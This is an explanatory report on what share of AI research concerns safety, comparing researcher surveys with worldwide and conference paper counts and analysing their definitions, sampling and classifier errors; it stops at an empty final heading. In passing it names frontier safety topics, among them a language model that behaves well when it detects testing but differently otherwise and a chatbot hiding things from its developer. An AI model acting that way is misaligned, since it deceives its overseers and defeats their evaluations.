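# How much AI research is about safety, and why so many researchers support it and so few do it

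## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, with few harmful side effects. It includes work as different as keeping a driverless car's vision reliable in fog and checking whether a chatbot hides things from the company that built it. Much other AI research is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper.

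Most AI researchers say they want more safety work than there is. In the autumn of 2023, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 70% of the researchers who answered the question said that safety research should get more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet safety makes up only a few percent of what the field publishes. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University that tracks research trends, counts AI articles from around the world, and according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 2% of them concern safety. At two leading conferences the figure is higher, 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026, by the count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. (ML stands for machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI: a program picks up a task from examples, where older software followed rules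 that a person wrote out.)

About 70% of researchers want more safety research, and about 2% of papers are safety research. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of papers, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Whether there is a gap, and how wide it is, depends on what each figure measures. Researchers may be hypocritical, or something may be holding them back, but these two figures alone don't show either.

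### Support, output and inputs

The survey figure measures researchers' stated support for safety research. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". A respondent can want society to do more safety research without planning to do any personally.

The question also asks only for a direction, without telling respondents the current level of safety research or asking for a target. Someone who wants safety to go from 2% of papers to 3% picks "more", and so might someone who wants it to be half the field. If all the supporters wanted only the smaller increase, they could get it and safety would still be a tiny share of AI research.

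Papers are a measure of output. They are the easiest evidence to collect, because they are public, list their dates and authors, and can be sorted by subject, but they aren't necessarily the best evidence. A paper that took five people a year counts the same as one that took one person a month, and unpublished work doesn't count at all. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a count of AI companies' own publications, begins with the caveat that its measurement is accurate but has a dubious link to what one wants to know. The conference count also misses a large part of safety work, which comes out as workshop papers, reports and blog posts and never goes through a main conference.

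Research can also be measured by its inputs, meaning the people, money and computing power that go into it before any paper exists. Computing power, or compute, matters far more in AI than in most sciences because developers train large models by running many specialized chips for weeks or months. It is also hard for outsiders to observe. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that AI companies make some of this information public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of compute among the suggested measures. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its own research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

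According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, Anthropic cautioned that the compute share cannot stand in for safety effort as a whole, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training the most advanced models. A team of fifty that spent its year reading transcripts and designing tests would look large in a headcount but could account for very little of the compute.

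Measuring support, inputs and output separately helps explain why so few researchers do safety work. If researchers want more of it but there are few jobs or grants, the cause may lie with employers and funders. If the jobs and grants exist but the papers still don't appear, the problems may be very hard, or the people working on them may publish elsewhere. Comparing only the percentage of researchers who support safety work with the percentage of papers about it doesn't show which explanation is right.

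### Shares and their denominators

All the output and input figures above are safety shares. A safety share is a fraction: the amount of safety work on top (the numerator) and the total amount of work of the same kind underneath (the denominator). The conference count shows the arithmetic. Its makers looked at 55,794 papers accepted at three conferences from 2019 through 2026 (one of the three, NeurIPS, had not yet taken place in 2026) and classed 2,328 of them as safety papers:

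2,328 ÷ 55,794 ≈ 4.2%

The 4.2% figure pools several years, so it is misleading on its own. Safety's share was 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, so quoting 4.2% as the current share understates it by about half.

A count of safety articles misleads in the other direction when it is given without the total number of AI articles. ETO found that the yearly number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, growing by 312%. AI research as a whole was also growing, and safety remained at about 2% of it.

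The share can also change with the set of AI papers it is measured against, even if the definition of safety stays the same. An earlier round of ETO's data also gave 2% for AI research overall. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers American authors published between 2017 and 2021 were about safety. Both figures can be right, because the 2% covers research worldwide and the 5% covers only American research.

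### The broad and narrow senses of "AI safety"

The numerator is harder to define because people in the field disagree about what "AI safety" means. ETO notes that the subject has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what counts. People commonly use the term in two senses, and much of the confusion about safety's share of AI research comes from switching between them.

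In the broad sense, AI safety research is any research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects when people use them. ETO uses a definition of this kind. The broad sense includes, for example, a paper on finding or fixing bias in a credit-scoring program that rejects applicants of one ethnic group more often than equally reliable applicants of another, because the bias is harmful and the designers presumably did not intend it. The paper counts as safety research even though it has nothing to do with very advanced AI and the program might be quite simple.

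The narrow sense, frontier safety research, covers the dangers of highly capable AI: systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, people who use them to do serious damage, loss of human control, and catastrophe generally. A typical paper might test whether a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) behaves well when it detects that it is being tested but differently when it doesn't. Such a paper is safety research in both senses, while the credit-scoring paper is safety research only in the broad sense. The conference count uses something close to the narrow sense, so it would put the credit-scoring paper in a separate class for ethics and fairness.

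The narrower conference count yields a larger share (8.3%) than ETO's broad definition (about 2%), probably because the denominators and dates differ. ETO divides by AI articles of every sort, in data that end in 2023, while the conference count's 2026 figure divides by the papers of two selective meetings. The two figures therefore don't show that frontier safety is a larger field than safety in general.

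Grace and colleagues gave the researchers they surveyed another definition, which counted any AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list the accompanying examples, which range from making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, to policy research on maximizing the public benefits of AI, to long-term existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. A respondent who answered "more" was counted in the same 70% whether they were thinking of biased credit scores or human extinction.

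### Who counts as an AI researcher

In most of the surveys, an AI researcher is someone who has recently published at a leading conference. Computer scientists treat these conferences much as other scientists treat their best journals, and reviewers reject most submissions. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at any of five such conferences or in one journal. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,329 answered the one about priority.

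This is a reasonable way to find people who do AI research at a high level, but others have sampled much more widely. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found its respondents through papers in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. The 4,260 respondents include people from other sciences who apply AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects, and 77% work in universities or research organizations. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. That question was quite different from the one about priority, so the two results don't contradict each other, but each survey on its own gives a rather different picture of what "AI researchers" think.

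The paper counts describe yet another population, one of papers rather than people. A researcher who publishes ten papers a year counts ten times as much as a colleague who publishes one, whereas in a survey the two count equally. ETO's count includes articles from any country that have English titles and abstracts, and leaves out those published only in Chinese. Universities and academies dominate the result. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of running totals, lists 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University for 2019 to 2024, 588 from Tsinghua University in Beijing and 326 from Microsoft. Anthropic's 6%, by contrast, describes one company's internal work over eight days, and some of that work will never become papers.

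The 70% also reflects opinions about an earlier state of the field than the one the 8.3% measures. Respondents in October 2023 were comparing the priority they wanted safety to have with the priority it had then. Safety's share at the three conferences rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after the survey closed. Some respondents who asked for more may feel that they have since got it, while others may want even more as AI systems have grown more powerful.

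The clearest test would be to ask researchers what they want and then check what those same people publish. Grace and colleagues promised their respondents anonymous results, so outsiders can't match answers to papers. Without that match, we can't rule out that hardly anyone is acting against their own opinion. A small group could be writing nearly all the safety papers while a large majority works on other things and sincerely wishes the group were bigger.

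### Candidate explanations

Several explanations could account for high support alongside a low share, and more than one may be at work.

- Part of the gap may come from measurement, since saying "more" in a survey costs nothing and respondents may mean something wider by "safety" than the people who count papers do.
- Jobs, grants and training places for safety work may be too few, or the people with the right skills may be: *AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, the subtitle of *Expert Survey* (2025), names a field that its text describes as short of qualified researchers.
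- Researchers may not know where effort would pay off, and the same survey, which rates 105 areas of research, reports considerable uncertainty about which of them would reduce risk most for a given amount of work.
- Academic careers may reward papers that beat earlier scores on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems), and capabilities research may offer more such tests to beat.
- Some researchers may doubt the danger or know little about the arguments for it, a pattern that Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found among the least concerned of 111 AI experts.
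- A researcher may think a safety problem important and still see no special reason to work on it now, which would fit the finding of Grace and colleagues that 54% rated one such problem very important or higher while respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.
- People outside the big AI companies may lack the compute or the access they need, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outside access built for studying AI systems in use will probably require legal protection for the researchers.
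- The companies that do have the compute and the models may put most of them into capabilities because that is what they expect customers to pay for.

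## What researchers say in surveys

The 70% figure comes from the largest of four surveys in which AI researchers said how much priority safety research should get. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in October 2023, after running two of the others in 2016 and 2022. Another team ran the other one in 2019. The 2019, 2022 and 2023 results were within two percentage points of each other.

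### The question and the answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues offered people $50 to take a survey of about sixteen minutes. They asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research" compared with its current priority, and 1,329 of the 2,778 respondents answered.

Respondents first read a definition of safety research that required the work to aim mainly at reducing risks, and to reduce them by more than better capabilities would anyway. A more accurate tumour detector would therefore not count merely because it makes fewer mistakes. The examples included interpretability, policy, existential risk and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about finding and reducing bias.

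The 70% combines the answers "more" and "much more". Grace and colleagues show the breakdown of all the answers only in a bar chart without figures. The labels on its scale stop at 40%, so neither answer can have received much more than that, and the supporters must have split fairly evenly between the two. Nearly all of the rise since 2016 had happened by 2022, when the combined figure was 68% (of 263 respondents).

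The 2019 survey, published as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), gives the full distribution of answers. It was sent to 3,030 researchers, most of whom had 2018 papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey, and 284 answered the safety questions. They read a different definition of safety research, which described it as work on making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what the operator intends. The examples were interpretability, good behavior under unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and matching the operator's true intentions. The definition and examples did not mention existential risk, policy or bias.

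The question was how much groups such as the tech industry, academia and governments should prioritize AI safety research relative to today.

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 4 | 1% |
| Less | 11 | 4% |
| About the same | 68 | 24% |
| More | 109 | 38% |
| Much more | 84 | 30% |
| I don't know | 8 | 3% |

The two answers in favor add up to 68%, or 70% without the people who didn't know. Only 15 of 284 people wanted less.

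So two quite different definitions produced almost the same result. Within the 2023 survey, the example about bias made no detectable difference either. The average answers of the people who saw it and the people who didn't were 0.03 standard deviations apart, well within chance. Perhaps researchers support safety work of every kind, or perhaps they respond to words like "safety" and "trustworthy" without paying much attention to the definition. Nobody in these surveys answered a question about frontier safety research alone, so the 70% doesn't show support for that in particular.

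### What "more" leaves out

The answer "more" doesn't specify a level, so researchers can give it and still want only a small share of research to be about safety. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each write ten papers a year, and 5% of the papers are about safety. Seventy of the researchers want to raise that share to 10%, and the other thirty are happy with it as it is.

Safety papers now: 5% × 1,000 = 50

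Safety papers the seventy want: 10% × 1,000 = 100

Papers on everything else, if the seventy get their wish: 900

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Five work on safety and write 5% of its papers, and 70 sincerely want more safety research. Five more people working full-time on safety would satisfy all 70 supporters, and nine in ten papers would still be about other things. Even if all ten safety researchers were supporters, the other 60 supporters would be working on something else and would still have as much safety research as they wanted.

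Even if the seventy supporters wanted safety to be half the field, twenty of them could work on other subjects without contradicting their views. Every supporter would have to do safety research only if the target were at least 70%. If the target is 50% and the share stays at 5%, some researchers who should move into safety aren't doing so. But we can't tell from the survey answers whether that is happening, because they don't include the target.

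The missing level also makes the answers hard to compare over time. If the share in the made-up field reached 10%, the seventy supporters would switch to "about the same", and measured support would fall from 70% to zero without anyone changing their mind. Steady support of 68 to 70% from 2019 to 2023 could therefore mean that researchers kept wanting a larger share than the current one, or that they had no particular share in mind.

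Respondents can also answer "more" without choosing what to cut. The 2023 question is about what "society" should do, and the 2019 one is about industry, academia and governments, but neither mentions cutting anything to make room. Another item in the 2023 survey suggests that many supporters don't want any cuts. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. If the people who answered that item resemble those who answered the one on priority, at least half of the supporters of safety research don't want AI progress to slow down.

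Zhang and colleagues did ask about personal sacrifices, but in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets by themselves. They asked respondents who opposed research on these weapons what they would do if their own organization took it up. Of everyone who got the weapons questions, 55% said they would actively avoid working on the project and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. These are only intentions, and it is easier to say you would resign than to do it. Still, they are closer to behavior than an opinion about what governments should prioritize. A similar question about safety might have asked whether respondents would change their research topic, or accept lower pay, to work on it.

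### Who answers and who doesn't

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted never answered. If worried researchers were keener to take part, the 70% is too high.

Several researchers made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Part of AI Impacts' money comes from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some respondents had to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher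 at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction and drew attention away from more urgent problems.

The 2019 survey isn't a fully independent check on this. Zhang and colleagues had a grant from Open Philanthropy, which has also funded AI Impacts, and two of them had written up the 2016 survey with Grace.

The criticisms of the wording apply less to the priority question than to the questions about extinction, because respondents can answer it without assuming anything about superhuman machines or estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But wording can greatly affect answers in this survey. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, though the two dates ought to be nearly the same. Grace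 and colleagues varied only the list of examples in the priority question. Answers might have been very different if the question had named a trade-off.

The survey's invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier rounds, where recipients could have found out more. About 3,270 people opened the questionnaire, and 492 of them left without answering anything. If all 492 had read the questions, disliked them as Dietterich did, and would not have answered "more", counting them would lower the 70% to about 59%. A much larger group, around 15,000 people, never opened the questionnaire and could judge it only from the emails.

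Grace and colleagues also checked whether their respondents were unusually interested in the subject. Only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when machines might outperform humans at everything, and 10.3% had thought that much about the social effects of such machines. On the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot about the matter were more worried, giving a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. A sample full of enthusiasts would therefore have overstated researchers' concern, but this doesn't appear to be such a sample.

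The respondents don't seem alarmist in their other answers either. Most (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked attributed other people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of people who did and didn't respond. The share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as high. The 2019 results suggest that neither imbalance matters much for the priority question. Zhang and colleagues found practically no difference between industry and academic researchers after controlling for other characteristics. Men averaged about half a point lower than other respondents on the five-point scale, so having too few women would make measured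 support slightly too low.

Respondents may still differ from non-respondents in opinion in ways that don't show up in job or gender. In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called "lilly" pointed out that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%, and argued that unconcerned researchers may not have bothered to respond. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, asked in reply how large the effect would have to be. He thought it implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, given how little the invitation revealed, and noted that the largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around 1.5 times.

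Christiano was discussing the extinction questions, but the same reasoning works for the priority question. Say that supporters of more safety research were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. For every 70 supporters who answered, the 30 others who answered then stand for 30*k* people in the field, and the true level of support is

70 ÷ (70 + 30*k*)

If supporters were 1.5 times as likely to respond as other researchers, true support is 61%. If they were twice as likely, it is 54%. Support falls below half only if they were more than about 2.3 times as likely, and at three times it is 44%. Non-response could easily have added ten points to the headline figure. For it to have turned a minority into a 70% majority, the gap in response rates would have to be much larger than any of the differences Grace and colleagues measured.

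A wider sample might not lower the figure. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish there often object to talk of extinction, but they seem unlikely to want less research on harms from AI. Mitchell also received an invitation but ignored it because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work.

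### Which dangers researchers have in mind

The survey in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), gives some idea of what researchers want safety research to protect people from. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 authors, offering no payment, and left a blank box for them to describe their main worry. Ananya Karanam, a researcher on the team, spent a summer sorting most of the 3,718 replies by hand, putting each into up to three categories.

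The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Nearly a quarter of the replies were about how people use AI after it leaves the lab. O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a counterweight to safety researchers' attention to long-term, speculative dangers.

The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the number of people who started the survey. The final analysis included only 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited, and Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, uses the 4% figure to compare the two surveys. Non-response is therefore at least as strong a reason to doubt the UCL results as the AI Impacts results.

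A bigger problem with the 3% figure is that the other 97% may also worry about existential risk. Each person named one worry, or occasionally a few, and even the most common got only 10.6%. In the AI Impacts survey, where respondents rated eleven scenarios one by one, 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey, 8.8% named misinformation. Concern surely didn't fall that far between October 2023 and June 2024, so most of the drop must come from asking for a single worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of mass disinformation could reasonably name the disinformation.

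The categories also split up related worries. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will share human values and stay under human direction, is a separate category with 4.0%. Advanced AI has 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety 1.6%, and loss of human agency 1.0%. Together with existential risk (3.4%), these add up to 12%, though the share of people is somewhat lower because one reply could count in more than one category. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, also warns against relying on the 3% alone, because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI, but still concludes that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns.

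The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order, despite the criticism that their survey was built around doom. False information came first, followed by manipulation of public opinion, which 79% rated a substantial or extreme concern. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, tied at 73%. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh of the eleven concerns, though more than 30% still rated it substantial or extreme.

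Most of the 70%, then, probably have the broad sense of safety in mind, meaning systems that are reliable, fair and hard to abuse. Frontier safety research also covers serious abuse but not unfairness, so the broad counts better show whether researchers are getting what they ask for.

Even those won't match perfectly, because safety research couldn't solve some of the problems respondents worry about. Besides jobs, they named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), hype (5.1%), bad regulation (4.0%) and the concentration of power in a few companies (3.9%). Someone with these worries might well tell AI Impacts that society should prioritize safety more, but have laws or taxes in mind.

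### Later surveys and respondents' own work

More recent surveys have asked related questions but have not repeated the priority question. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how government funding for AI should change in different areas, and found strong support for healthcare and education and much weaker support for the military. Those are areas of application, so the answers provide little evidence about views on safety research. The 2025 expert survey of 105 research areas covers priorities within safety, not how much of AI research should be about safety.

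A survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, made respondents choose between designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can). Seventy-seven percent put the first ahead and 23% the second. This is better evidence than a question that lets respondents ask for more safety research without giving anything up. But the first option isn't safety research. Someone who builds software for reading X-rays and has never worked on safety could easily choose it.

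There is even less information about what respondents themselves work on. Grace and colleagues asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest, but used the answers to study how fast those areas were progressing. They didn't ask how much safety work anyone had done, as another commenter, Joshua Blake, noted under Grace's post.

The closest survey measure of how many researchers have worked on safety comes from 2019. Before asking about priority, Zhang and colleagues had the same 284 people rate their familiarity with safety research from 0 to 4, where 4 meant "very familiar (e.g., you have worked on the topic)". Forty-two people, or 15%, chose 4. Safety made up only 0.3% of papers at leading conferences that year, but the two figures measure different things. The survey's definition of safety research included robustness and interpretability, which many machine learning researchers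 work on at some point, and one old project could be enough for a 4. Someone who had read a lot about safety research but done none could also choose 4.

Support for safety research was only weakly related to how familiar researchers were with it. On a scale where 0 means "about the same" priority and 1 means "more", the line that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the answers rises from 0.7 for people who had never heard of safety research to 1.1 for the most familiar. Researchers who knew almost nothing about safety work still tended to want more of it, so support was not limited to people with a professional stake in the subject. But those researchers may not have thought much about their answers.

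Although the results are anonymous, these figures allow a rough check on whether the people who support safety research also do it. Of the 284 respondents, 193 wanted safety research to have more priority. Even if all 42 people who chose "very familiar" were among them, at least 151 supporters, more than three quarters, did not choose that category, for which Zhang and colleagues gave having worked on the topic as an example. Some of the 151 may have done a little safety research and modestly chosen 3. Most probably wanted more safety research but worked on something else, like the sixty supporters in the made-up field.

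## Counting the papers

There are too many AI papers for anyone to read them all, so people who want to count the safety papers choose a set of papers, define safety research, and have a program called a classifier sort the set, usually by title and abstract. Their estimates of safety's share range from about 2% to 17%. The most useful recent figures are about 3% of AI articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024, and 8.3% of the papers at two leading conferences in 2026. Safety's share is rising in every count that shows a trend.

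### AI articles worldwide

The widest count comes from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles on every subject. ETO's *Documentation* explains that it found the AI articles using models trained on arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags. ETO ran these models on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract.

This standard is very broad. About a third of the AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were about computer vision and 15% were about robotics, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. In the newest data, from ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, roughly 10% have a medical use. A paper by a hospital team that used existing software to read X-rays counts as an AI article, even if the team never considered submitting to a machine learning conference.

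ETO used another classifier to find the safety articles. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be relevant and marked whether each was about safety. They then assembled 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words, and combined the rules' results into provisional labels for a larger set of articles. ETO trained a statistical model on those labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles.

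ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both times it put safety at about 2% of AI research. This is weak evidence that the share held steady, because the two periods have five of their six years in common, so even a big change in 2023 would have had a limited effect on the overall share.

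### How a growing share can stay at 2%

Safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, which means that there were 4.15 times as many in 2022 as in 2017. AI articles as a whole grew by 121%, or 2.21 times. Safety's yearly share therefore grew by a factor of

4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9

So the share nearly doubled in five years, while the headline figure was a single 2% for the whole period.

ETO puts the number of AI articles for those six years at about 1.2 million, which is enough for a rough estimate of the share at each end. If both kinds of article grew by a constant percentage each year, the numbers are:

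| | 2017 | 2022 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 130,000 | 287,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Safety articles | 2,200 | 9,100 | 30,000 |
| Safety share | 1.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The six-year totals come from ETO, and the single-year figures are estimates. The totals give a pooled share of 2.5% rather than 2%, probably because they are rounded. If the true pooled share was exactly 2%, the yearly share rose from about 1.4% to 2.5%.

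In the newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, even the pooled share is higher than 2%. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organization, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. It also lists 459,932 AI articles from China, 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide. The pooled share is therefore about 3%.

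56,000 ÷ 1,840,000 ≈ 3.0%

Because the percentages are rounded, the true figure could be from about 2.9% to 3.2%. Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may also come from revisions ETO has made to its database since the earlier editions. Still, 3% is the better figure to quote now.

The same data give shares for individual countries. The last column of this table shows the 2024 share divided by the 2019 share, calculated from the growth rates as above.

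| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles | Safety share | Growth in yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 1.2 times |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 1.7 times |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 1.5 times |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 2.0 times |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 5.1 times |

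Safety's share of AI articles rose in all six countries. But total AI article output grew by 119% in China and 212% in India, the countries with the lowest safety shares, compared with 35% in the United States. As China and India produce more of the world's AI articles, safety's worldwide share rises more slowly than it would if the mix of countries stayed the same.

Semafor reported older figures, for 2017 to 2021, of 5% for the United States and 1% for China. The growth rates show the American share rising, even though the current figure of 4.5% is lower. ETO has changed how it links authors to organizations, which has greatly changed its national figures. In the 2017–2022 edition, 40% of safety articles had American authors. The figure was 30% in the next edition and is 21% now. American safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so much of that drop probably comes from a change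 in the records.

### Errors in the worldwide count

ETO tested its safety classifier on articles that staff had labelled by hand. Of the articles the classifier tagged as safety, 73.1% were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test (its recall). If it did equally well on the whole database, the number of articles it wrongly tagged would nearly offset the number it missed, and the database would contain about 27,500 safety articles, compared with the 30,000 it tagged.

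The test articles weren't typical AI articles. ETO also gives the average of the classifier's scores on safety and non-safety articles, and these figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety. The classifier wrongly tagged about 13% of the others. It must wrongly tag a much smaller share of AI articles in general, because it tags only about 2.5% of them in total. The test must therefore have contained many borderline cases, so we can't use it to estimate the false-alarm rate on ordinary articles.

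That rate matters a lot because nearly all AI articles are about something other than safety, so even rare false alarms add up. Call the number of AI articles *N*, the number of tagged articles *T*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*. If *S* is the number of real safety articles, then

*T* = *r* × *S* + *f* × (*N* − *S*)

and therefore

*S* = (*T* − *f* × *N*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

With 1.2 million AI articles, 30,000 tags and a recall of 79.8%, the results are:

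| False-alarm rate | Real safety articles | Real safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37,600 | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 30,300 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 22,800 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 7,700 | 0.6% |

The published total is about right if the classifier wrongly tags one ordinary article in 200 as safety research, but if it wrongly tags one in 50, three quarters of the articles it counted are not about safety. The higher rate seems unlikely, since most articles on topics like robot arms look nothing like safety research. Only testing the classifier on a random sample of AI articles could settle the question.

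Better software wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. When a second group of researchers labelled 256 of the articles using the same definition, their labels matched the original ones only 75% of the time.

Another possible problem with the growth figures is that the rules, according to ETO, were based partly on an article's year of publication. If the classifier learned from this that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it would tag more of them regardless of their content, and some of the 315% growth would come from the method. This is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because the conference counts below used only titles and abstracts and found even faster growth.

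ETO is part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Semafor reported had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Such a funder might welcome evidence that safety is neglected, but if ETO had wanted the share to look small, it would have chosen a narrow definition of safety instead of a very broad one.

### Papers at the leading conferences

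The conference count covers the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety (in roughly the narrow sense), reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
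|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which probably makes little difference because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. A bigger weakness is that the makers published no error rate with these results. They published the classifier's reasoning for every safety paper, though, so anyone can look for mistakes.

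In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the same three, another general AI conference, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. They collected 69,344 papers, of which 69,290 had usable abstracts.

Silva and Oduro sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, a language model put each paper into one of four classes, similar to those in the conference count, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when the class was unclear. This kept 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model then went through those papers' abstracts again, with longer instructions, and classified safety as the main goal, an equal goal or a side note. They dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers.

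By this count, safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time.

To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to a model from a different family, Gemma 4. The models' answers matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to the paper for it to stay in.

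The 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass the second stage, so two models that passed papers at random would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. For the second stage it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have given about 72% agreement:

(0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

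Kappa was 0.89 for the first stage. Silva and Oduro call the second-stage judgment their weakest label, though they point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which allows for this, was 0.79.

Mistakes at the second stage could change the size of safety's share but not its trend. Without that stage, safety would be 4.6% of the papers from all six years instead of 3.1%. Each year's share would be about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher, and the share would still rise steeply.

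One of the two researchers also checked the papers on which the models disagreed. At the first stage, the study's model was right on only 12 of 30. Its 18 errors were all papers it should have dropped, as one would expect from a model told to keep doubtful cases. At the second stage, the researcher agreed with the study's model on 29 of 34.

### Two counts of the same papers

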